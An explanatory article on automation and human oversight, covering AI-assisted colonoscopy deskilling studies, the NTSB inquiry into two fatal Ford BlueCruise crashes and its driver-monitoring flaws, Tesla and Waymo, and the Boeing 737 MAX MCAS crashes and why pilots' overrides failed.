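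Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Seven programmers who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, while four who had it write all the code averaged 39%. But the programmers chose their own approach, and those who asked about concepts may already have been keener to learn. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what anyone would remember a month later. The experiment also does not show that AI damages skills people already have.

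People may also give up sooner on problems they could solve. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI improved their results while they had it, but without it they did worse and were more likely to give up. Persistence can decline much faster than ability, so something like this could have happened in Poland within three months.

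The results for the less experienced Norwegian endoscopists show why studies of learners need a comparison group. These endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The higher rate at the end than at the start may reflect a change in who did the procedures, because the three who had found the fewest polyps did 299 of the 678 procedures in the first phase and only 56 of the 476 in the last. Adjusted for who did the procedures, the odds ratio between these phases was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). The last phase took place an average of 17 months after the first. Without a group that trained for those months without AI, it is impossible to say whether these endoscopists had already reached their natural level or whether the AI had held them back.

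### A trial that could settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist would work under both conditions in a random order. This design works best when the effect of the first condition wears off before the second begins. Deskilling may not wear off, and researchers want to find out whether it does.

A more reliable study would randomly assign endoscopists to start using AI now or a year later. Both groups would also work without AI on randomly chosen days throughout the year, so a change in patients or national policy would affect them equally. At the end of the year, the first group would give up AI for several months. If its unaided detection had fallen and then recovered, the cause was probably a habit, but if it stayed low, the endoscopists had probably lost some skill. The researchers should record inspection times and count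 small and advanced adenomas separately.

Such a trial would need about 1,190 unaided procedures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 23%, and about 7,700 in each group for a fall to 26%. Both figures are minimums, because procedures by the same endoscopist tend to have similar results. Researchers could supplement the trial more cheaply by showing endoscopists the same recorded colonoscopies, with known polyps, before and after a period of using AI. This would remove differences between patients, but it would not test how well endoscopists handle the camera.

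### Does practice without AI help?

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, argue that losing some unaided skill is not always harmful. Endoscopists who spend less effort searching for polyps may have more attention for exposing the whole lining and deciding which growths matter. The danger comes when a hospital does not preserve the skills it needs for times when the AI is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or simulation, and separate audits of performance with and without AI. Another letter published alongside theirs recommends AI-off sessions for trainees.

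Neither letter cites a trial of such practice, and the Polish study gives some reason to doubt that it would work. After AI was introduced, the endoscopists still did 648 of their 1,382 eligible procedures (47%) without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, that much unaided work did not prevent it. One possible reason is that an endoscopist who misses an adenoma in ordinary work usually does not find out. Practice on simulated or recorded procedures could reveal each miss immediately, without depriving any patient of the software's help.

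In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study "hypothesis-generating" and said that researchers should first establish whether the effect is real. Hospitals can start the separate audits before then, because an audit can reveal a decline whatever its cause. A hospital whose software fails can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy, but nobody gets a warning when working software misses a polyp. Endoscopists therefore need to keep searching for themselves while the AI is on, and an audit of unaided procedures measures that only indirectly.

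## Hands-free driving: the Ford BlueCruise crashes

Many new cars offer *partial driving automation*, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over whenever the system fails to handle something. Engineers call this Level 2, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (no driver needed anywhere). The driver remains responsible throughout and may have only a few seconds to notice a stopped car. But most of the driver's work is now monitoring, which people do badly when the automation usually works.

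Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways at up to 80 mph. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise drove into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, in crashes eight days apart that killed a total of three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). The cars had recorded where their drivers were looking, which investigators usually have to guess.

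### How the car judges attention

A *driver monitoring system* uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive, and warns the driver if not. Some cars infer attention from small forces on the steering wheel. In hands-free mode, the Mach-E relies on a camera on the steering column to track the driver's eyes and head. The system assigns the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments or the central touchscreen, and treats the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windscreen.

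If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car displays a warning and usually sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the chime sounds three seconds after the visual warning. The warnings then become more urgent, and eventually the car brakes to a crawl or a stop. But a glance at the windscreen as short as 0.2 seconds normally resets the five-second timer.

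This rule limits the length of a single glance but not the total time the driver spends looking away, so a driver could look away for 4.8 of every five seconds for an entire journey without getting a warning. Ford also designed the system to detect only distraction, so it does not check whether the driver is sleepy or drunk.

### San Antonio: glances that reset the timer

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10, following touchscreen directions to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the middle lane. The NTSB could not establish why, but its driver's blood alcohol was probably above 0.3 grams per decilitre, nearly four times the Texas legal limit for driving.

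The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had come upon the Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time.

The Ford had warned its driver 29 seconds before the impact and again 8 seconds before it, each time because he had looked away for at least five seconds. During the last five seconds, the camera recorded six glances:

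| Driver looked at | Duration | Distance the car covered |
|---|---|---|
| Touchscreen | 1.4 seconds | 47 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 13 metres |
| Touchscreen | 1.6 seconds | 53 metres |
| Road | 0.4 seconds | 13 metres |
| Touchscreen | 1.0 second | 33 metres |
| Road | 0.2 seconds | 7 metres |

The system classed the Ford driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because every look at the road reset the timer. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph and killed the Honda's driver. The Ford driver told police he had seen little more than "a black thing".

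When the second warning sounded, the Honda was about 267 metres ahead and nothing in the road's layout hid it. The driver apparently looked up, since the warnings did not escalate, but the warning did not make him aware of the danger, and he went back to the touchscreen.

Laboratory research helps explain how someone can look at a road and miss a stopped car. In a study by Wolfe and colleagues, people needed less than half a second of video to detect an obvious hazard when half of the scenes contained one. In a later experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, participants missed 57% of the hazards when only 1% of scenes contained one. A stopped car in the middle lane of a quiet highway is much rarer than that.

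### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford at about 72 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95, where the limit was 45 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, according to the police, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Two men died, one who was standing on the road and one who was getting out of his car.

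The NTSB estimated from a hospital test that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A laboratory also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, in her blood.

The driver had received one warning, 26 seconds before the impact. For the last five seconds, the monitoring system recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the windscreen. Yet a picture from the same camera, taken two seconds before the impact, shows her holding a dark object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Her phone records show no call or text message at that moment, but investigators could not examine the phone for other activity.

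They tested whether a phone in that position could fool the system. In a parked Mach-E, a man copied the driver's posture and looked at a phone held just above the wheel, then at markers around the windscreen. The system recorded his gaze at the phone as "Front Windshield" whether he held it upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without the phone, the system correctly recorded his gaze as off the road. The camera sits below the phone, so it captures a face pointing forwards but not the phone in front of that face.

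The test involved no driving and used only one man and one phone. That is enough to demonstrate the flaw, but it does not prove that the woman was reading her phone. A drunk driver going 27 mph over the limit at three in the morning might have crashed even without automation.

A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford may have hidden the stopped cars from view before it swerved around them. The Ford saved only two seconds of data on the traffic ahead, too little to show when the view cleared. The NTSB still concluded that an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit would probably have had time to at least start avoiding the Elantra.

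### Why the cars did not brake

Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars but did not act in either. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before the impact. The software gave the detection a confidence of 0, and emergency braking requires 5. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for any driver to react. In San Antonio, the module that should have saved the sensor data recorded nothing about the crash.

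These failures can happen when every part is working. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. At long range, the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason is also dangerous. Ford told investigators it would not expect current camera-and-radar emergency braking to respond to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. The owner's manual warned about several of the system's weaknesses but did not specifically mention the 65 mph cut-off.

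The driver may therefore be the only protection against a stopped car on a fast, quiet road at night. Drivers also see little reason to keep watching in those conditions.

The car's speed controls added to the danger in Philadelphia. The Mach-E can read speed limits and adjust its cruising speed, but drivers can use BlueCruise with this function off, or set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. It must have been off in Philadelphia, because the car was going faster than the highest setting allows. Had it been on, that setting would still have let the Ford approach the stopped cars at 65 mph. Drivers can also turn off emergency braking while using BlueCruise, although neither of these drivers had.

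A new US standard requires emergency braking to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, by day or night, and to activate at speeds up to about 90 mph. Most new cars have until September 2029 to comply. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. In the crash data it cites, hitting the vehicle at 39 mph instead of 74 mph reduces the probability of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. But the standard does not specify how much a car travelling above 62 mph must slow down, so a manufacturer could comply with much less braking.

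### Measuring attention in seconds and metres

*Glance length* is how long a driver looks away from the road at one time. US guidelines for in-car screens recommend a maximum of two seconds. The San Antonio driver's last three glances at the touchscreen all met that guideline.

*Total eyes-off-road time* is the combined length of a driver's glances away from the road over a period. The San Antonio driver looked away for four of the last five seconds before the crash. Including the longer glances that had triggered the two warnings, he looked away for at least 14 of the last 34 seconds, and the data do not cover that whole period.

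Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, uses both measures. For top ratings, it requires a warning after three seconds of looking away, and another type of warning when shorter glances add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. Under the three-second limit, the San Antonio driver's second warning would have come at least two seconds earlier. The rule on repeated glances might not have helped, because he may have looked at the road for two seconds between the warnings.

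*Time to collision* is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. Two seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's sensors were tracking the Genesis, 71 metres ahead and moving at about 49 mph. The Ford was closing on it at only about 22 mph, so the time to collision was 7.3 seconds. The Elantra was almost as far ahead, at 64 metres, but it was stationary, so the time to collision was two seconds. Two sets of tail lights at that distance may look alike to a driver glancing up.

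*Takeover time* is the time from a warning, or from when a hazard becomes visible, until the driver brakes or steers. It can make drivers look safer than they are. A driver may grab the wheel within a second but need longer to understand what is happening. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so an average would leave out both Ford drivers. A study must therefore also report how many drivers failed to respond.

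Drivers in a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens responded more slowly to hazards after longer glances away from the road. The hazards appeared about 2.5 seconds ahead, just after drivers looked back at the road. After glances of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and none crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. They were driving manually, so the delay may be longer for someone who has left the steering to the car.

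Speed determines how much road a glance uses up. At 72 mph a car covers 32.2 metres per second, or about 97 metres in three seconds. In Philadelphia, the shape of the road allowed a view of about 160 metres. Suppose that a driver looks away for three seconds just as a stopped car comes into view, takes 1.5 seconds to respond, and then brakes as hard as a good car can on a dry road (1 g):

| | At 72 mph | At 45 mph |
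|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the stopped car comes into view | 160 metres | 160 metres |
| Covered while looking away | 97 metres | 60 metres |
| Covered before braking | 48 metres | 30 metres |
| Left for braking | 15 metres | 70 metres |
| Needed to stop | 53 metres | 21 metres |
| Result | Hits the car at about 61 mph | Stops 49 metres short |

The example assumes that nothing blocks the view and that the driver only brakes, although steering around the car might also work. Even a driver who never glanced away would have only 59 metres to spare at 72 mph, less than two seconds of travel. Driving at the speed limit would have made the same lapse of attention survivable.

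### Causes, recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation display. It attributed this distraction to over-reliance on BlueCruise. The system's inability to detect the Honda contributed to the crash, as did the Honda's position in the road, which may have resulted from its driver's drinking.

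The agency blamed the Philadelphia crash on alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis; distraction, probably by a phone; and, again, over-reliance. It listed two contributing factors, speeding and Ford's failure to integrate the car's speed controls properly with BlueCruise.

The evidence for distraction is strong in San Antonio, but over-reliance is an inference in both cases. The NTSB did not interview either driver, and people also look at navigation screens and phones in ordinary cars. Still, the inference is reasonable for San Antonio. A person who steers by hand while looking away for four seconds out of five will probably start to drift out of the lane, and this gives them a strong reason to look up. BlueCruise removed that reason by keeping the car centred.

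The NTSB made six new recommendations, which it has no power to enforce. It asked Ford to add warnings for repeated short glances away from the road, to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and to warn drivers soon enough to minimise the time they spend looking away. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and set tighter limits on speeding. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, to require similar driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation. The other recommendations concern federal design guidelines, data recording and automatic crash reports to manufacturers.

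Crash reporting is a serious weakness. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. From July 2021 through December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all manufacturers. Most of Tesla's reports began with data its cars had transmitted. *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (Funk, 2026) reports that the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, warned against concluding from such counts that Tesla's system is worse.

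Ford said that it would give the recommendations "serious consideration". Its statement, published by CarPro, also said that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was "a key factor in these incidents". Alcohol played a part in the Philadelphia crash, but in San Antonio the person who had been drinking was in the stopped Honda, and police found no signs of intoxication in the Ford driver. The absence of equipment failures is not very reassuring, because it means that a system working as designed failed to brake for a stopped car and classed a distracted driver as attentive.

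### What happens as drivers get used to the system

Two crashes cannot show how drivers usually behave, but the NTSB also cites several studies of ordinary driving. These found that when partial automation is on, people do more things unrelated to driving and look away from the road for longer. In two four-week field trials, Reagan and colleagues found that drivers handled phones and in-car devices more. The second trial, which had three groups of drivers, also compared a newer system with an older one from the same manufacturer. The newer system could steer continuously for longer, and drivers did considerably more tasks unrelated to driving when using it. Better automation may therefore lead to worse monitoring, as Bainbridge feared, although the two systems may also have differed in other ways.

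Four weeks is long enough for habits to start forming, but not to show what drivers do after a year. A survey of regular users by Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli gives some indication of longer-term behaviour. Owners of cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things while the automation was on, and considered this safer than doing them while driving manually. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, although none of the cars was. Surveys rely on people's own accounts, but the large gap between manufacturers suggests that design or advertising affects what drivers believe.

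Reminders seem to change the behaviour the car measures more reliably than they change attention. In another study of everyday driving, by Mueller and colleagues, drivers of cars that required hands on the wheel triggered a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. Drivers who get so many warnings either keep forgetting the rule or have learned that they can wait for the reminder. Both BlueCruise drivers had received a warning in the 30 seconds before the crash and apparently responded to it.

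An experiment by Victor and colleagues showed that drivers can see a hazard ahead and still fail to act because they expect the car to deal with it. Even a camera that tracked gaze perfectly would class such a driver as fully attentive.

An alternative is to have drivers share the steering with the system. Research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura suggests that they stay more engaged when the system keeps to the lane less precisely. People in the 1993 experiment likewise monitored unsteady automation better, but here the imperfection is small and the driver can feel it. Shared steering cannot help in hands-free mode, where the driver is not steering.

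None of this shows whether reminders prevent crashes. Manufacturers could learn much more by randomly assigning cars to different warning rules through software updates, then comparing drivers' glances, hard braking and crashes. Serious crashes are rare, so such a trial would need a very large number of cars, which manufacturers already have on the road.

Partial automation did not lower crash rates in a study by Cicchino, of the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The study compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to current systems, and it does not show that partial automation causes harm. But it supports the view, which Homendy expressed at the NTSB hearing, that these systems are mainly a convenience.

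### Tesla's reminders, recall and a fatal override

Regulators had seen the same problem with Tesla's Autopilot. In 2016, a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The car monitored attention through force on the steering wheel, and it had detected the driver's hands for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. Two years later, in a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on a phone.

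In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers might not prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update that made warnings more prominent and added checks. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had received it were still crashing.

Better monitoring would not prevent every crash of this kind. In July 2026, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver had overridden the driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator before a fatal crash. Drivers need this override, for example to get out of the way when the car slows down for no reason, but it can also cancel protection they need. On the Mach-E, pressing the accelerator can override emergency braking. A car that ignored the pedal would take away user control to prevent misuse. A more promising design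 might give a distinct warning when pressing the accelerator is preventing automatic braking, and treat a long, hard press differently from a light one.

By late 2026, European and American rules had moved further apart. Since July, the European Union has required all new cars to have systems that warn distracted drivers. The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB completed its report in March. CBT News reported at the time that NHTSA had three pending investigations into BlueCruise. Congress had also told the government to require technology to prevent drunk driving in new cars, with a final rule due by November 2024. NHTSA planned to finish analysing public comments on the idea by November 2026 but had set no date for a rule.

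### Would it be safer to remove the driver?

Some people argue that a car should either help an active driver or drive itself completely, because partial automation combines the disadvantages of both. A driverless car has no drunk or distracted person to bring back to the task, and its maker cannot leave the hardest situations to a person who has stopped watching. Partial automation depends on a driver whose chance of detecting an error (d in the earlier formula for harm) may be falling. A driverless car has no such driver, so its error rate (e) has to be very low.

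The best-known evidence comes from Waymo, whose driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is a large difference over a large distance, but it comes from Waymo's own analysis and depends on which human drivers count as comparable. People who drive drunk or exhausted raise the human crash rate. Avoiding their crashes is a benefit of driverless cars, but the gap would probably be smaller against a sober, attentive person in a new car with good emergency braking. The evidence on deaths is weaker. At the US average of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only three or four deaths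 over that distance, too few for a precise comparison.

The comparison also doesn't show what would happen if Ford removed the driver from a Mach-E. Waymo built its cars to drive without anyone watching and chooses where they operate. A Mach-E that cannot recognise a stopped car when travelling at 72 mph would be more dangerous with nobody in the driver's seat, because most drivers do look up in time.

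Waymo has also had recent trouble on highways. On 11 November 2026, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets.

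## The Boeing 737 MAX: an override that depended on seconds

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control function on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, was conventional software that followed a few fixed rules, not AI. It is relevant here because its design relied on pilots to recover from its errors, and official inquiries examined that reliance in detail after two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

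On both flights, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The pilots could override it in several ways, and both crews used at least one.

### How MCAS worked

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up further when the angle was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small adjustable wing at the tail. Pilots also adjust the stabiliser, which they call trimming, so that they do not have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

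The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS originally worked. The system acted only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the measured angle was above a threshold. If the pilots used their electric trim switches, the nose-down movement stopped, but MCAS started again five seconds after they let go if the reading was still high. A sensor stuck on a high reading could therefore trigger repeated nose-down commands.

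The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees as part of a change that let MCAS work at lower speeds, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Because MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, its longest single command grew from about two seconds to about nine.

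Pilots had four ways to resist it:

| Control | What it did | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Control column | Raised the nose directly | Did not stop MCAS, and got heavier as the stabiliser moved |
| Electric trim switches | Stopped and reversed the movement | MCAS could start again after five seconds |
| Cut-out switches | Disconnected MCAS from the stabiliser | Also disconnected the electric trim switches |
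| Hand-turned trim wheel | Moved the stabiliser without electric power | Slow, and very heavy at high speed |

### Two Lion Air flights

The fault first appeared the day before the Lion Air crash, on the same aircraft with a different crew. A mechanic had just fitted a refurbished sensor on the left side, and it read about 20 degrees too high. During take-off, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off and did not stop. The captain's speed and altitude readings also differed from the first officer's.

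After several nose-down commands, the captain used the cut-out switches. He then switched the system back on, saw the problem return almost at once and switched the system off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta using the trim wheel. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure credits a third pilot travelling in the cockpit with recognising the problem and telling the crew what to do. After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments but not his use of the cut-out switches, which would have been the most useful thing for the next crew to know.

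The crew of flight 610 faced the same alarms. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. The pilots reversed the first two nose-down commands with electric trim, then lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS inactive. After they raised the flaps, MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered it each time but did not fully reverse the last few commands, and the aircraft hit the sea 13 minutes after take-off.

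Even a reliable recovery is more likely to fail at some point if the crew has to repeat it. If a crew had a 95% chance of fully reversing each command, independently of the others, its chance of reversing 20 in a row would be about 36%.

### Why the cut-out switches did not save flight 302

The Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. In November 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had issued an emergency directive about false angle-of-attack readings. Pilots were to set the cut-out switches and leave them there for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines had added this to its flight manual.

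The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) reconstructs the flight from its recorders. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one showed about 15. The captain's stick shaker went off. The crew tried three times to engage the autopilot. It stayed on only the third time, for about half a minute. Four seconds after it disconnected, the flaps were fully up and MCAS acted for the first time. In the table below, one unit of stabiliser position is about one degree, and a lower number means the stabiliser is pushing the nose further down.

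| Time since MCAS first acted | Event | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | MCAS lowers the nose for nine seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 units |
| 14 seconds | The captain trims the nose up for about two seconds | 2.3 units |
| 22 seconds | MCAS acts again | Moving down |
| 28 seconds | The captain trims the nose up for nine seconds | Back to 2.3 units |
| 38 seconds | The crew sets the cut-out switches | 2.3 units |
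| 43 seconds | MCAS issues a third command, without effect | 2.3 units |
| 1 minute 49 seconds | The first officer tries the trim wheel and reports that it is not working | About 2.3 units |
| 3 minutes 11 seconds | Electric trim is on again | 2.3 units |
| 3 minutes 21 seconds | MCAS acts for about five seconds | 2.3 to 1 unit |
| 3 minutes 44 seconds | The recordings end | |

The cut-out switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in a dangerous position. The captain had reversed the second nose-down command but very little of the first. With the electric trim disconnected, the pilots had to hold the nose up by pulling on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms). The nose rose when both pilots pulled and sank when only one did.

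The crew could not turn the trim wheel, which should have let them move the stabiliser back by hand. The load on the stabiliser was probably too great. The engines were still near take-off power, and 43 seconds after the crew set the switches, the aircraft exceeded its maximum speed of 340 knots. Faster air pushes harder on the stabiliser, and pulling on the column adds to the load.

The recorded rates suggest that if the crew had used electric trim for about 11 more seconds before setting the cut-out switches, the stabiliser would have returned to where it was before MCAS first acted. According to a note in the FAA's directive, pilots could use electric trim first. The order was important because the switches disabled electric trim, which was the easiest way to move the stabiliser back.

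The crew then apparently turned powered trim back on. The recorder does not store the position of the cut-out switches, but it registered two brief inputs from the pilots' trim switches, which it can do only when the cut-out is off. Restoring power went against the directive, though it was understandable after two and a half minutes of pulling. The two inputs were too short to help, and five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time.

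### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column and, if the movement continued, follow a memorised procedure that included using the cut-out switches. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA rules and guidance. According to the House committee, federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds.

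Because Boeing assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly, it rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That rating did not require backup hardware such as a second sensor. In terms of the earlier formula for harm, Boeing accepted a single point of failure because it assumed that detection (d) and recovery (r) would be close to 1.

Boeing had evidence that the four-second assumption could be wrong. In a flight simulator, one of its own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers, although the committee concedes that the company had no legal duty to do so. One pilot's result can't establish the average response time, but it shows that an expert could take much longer than four seconds.

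On flight 302, the captain was pulling on the column by the end of the first nose-down command, so he had noticed that something was wrong. He first trimmed against MCAS 14 seconds after it started, and the crew used the cut-out switches after 38 seconds. Measuring only the first reaction would have made the crew look better prepared than it was, as it does with drivers who grab the wheel before they understand the danger.

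### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. They did not face a stick shaker or warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. A validation test for a medical device would normally have to recreate such conditions if they affected a critical task.

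The missing alarms mattered because they pointed to different problems. A stick shaker warns of a stall, and pilots usually respond to a stall by lowering the nose, which MCAS was already doing. For more than two minutes of flight 302, the stick shaker was active while another alarm warned that the aircraft was flying too fast. The crew also had an anti-ice warning and, at times, a spoken "don't sink" alert. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts might affect pilots' responses.

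The MAX was also supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. This alert could have pointed towards the cause, but it did not work on most of the fleet. The House committee found that Boeing knew this and kept delivering the aircraft without telling the FAA or pilots.

The gap in testing was already known in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry described the existing methods for assessing human error as not "very satisfactory". In its 2019 report, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure might cause. It also asked for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

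### What US rules require

One US certification rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, deals directly with how crews use cockpit equipment. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and crews must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help crews manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make when using it. The rule excludes some errors, including skill errors in flying the aircraft by hand.

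MCAS's problem began with a sensor, so the requirements for predictable behaviour and effective intervention are more relevant than the part about managing errors, which would cover a pilot who selects the wrong setting. Pilots had never heard of MCAS, so they could hardly predict what it would do. The Phnom Penh Post reports that Indonesian investigators found no information about MCAS in the flight manual or crew training.

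The rule does not specify how many seconds a crew must have to intervene, so the manufacturer and regulator still have to judge how quickly people can respond. New versions of old aircraft also do not always have to meet newer rules. The NTSB based its criticism on other sections, including one that requires alerts to be intelligible even when several occur at once.

Formal compliance gave little protection in this case. After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but identified no "noncompliances". The House committee took this as evidence that the certification system itself was inadequate.

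### Were the crews and mechanics at fault?

The evidence partly supports the argument that competent maintenance and better flying would have prevented the crashes. The Indonesian inquiry blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019). Lion Air's maintenance crews had failed to notice that the replacement sensor was miscalibrated. Photographs that a mechanic supplied as proof of the repair showed a different aircraft.

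On flight 302, the pilots left the engines near take-off power and did not fully correct the trim before using the cut-out switches. The first officer suggested the switches, although he had only 361 hours of flying experience. The captain had more than 8,000 hours, including 103 on the MAX.

Investigators disagreed about how much weight to give the crew's actions. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian report named only MCAS activation as the probable cause. NTSB (2022), unusually, published its own comments after the Ethiopian bureau left them out. It agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. John Lauber, a former NTSB member quoted in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, said investigators should have examined more fully why the crew failed to take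 meaningful action.

In its 2019 report, the NTSB had already answered the broader claim that the pilots were the problem. The three crews all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The agency argued that because people make mistakes under pressure, a design should limit the consequences of their mistakes. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that designers should not build in flaws and expect pilots to compensate for them.

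Arithmetic also counts against Boeing's assumption. If 99 crews in 100 could handle the failure, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen crews would crash is about 1 in 3,400. These crews were not a random sample, and two of them flew for the same airline, so the figure is only a rough guide. Better flying might have saved flight 302, but the design was still unsafe, because an aircraft sold worldwide has to be safe with the crews that airlines employ.

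### An override has a deadline

An override prevents harm only if people can finish using it while recovery is still possible:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until recovery becomes impossible

Pilots can run out of time to use an override well before the accident. The Ethiopian crew set the cut-out switches about three minutes before the crash, but the trim wheel no longer worked for them when they tried it. A test that recorded only whether they found the right switches would have counted this as a success. A better test would continue until the aircraft was stable, include all the alarms and report the slowest crews' times as well as the average.

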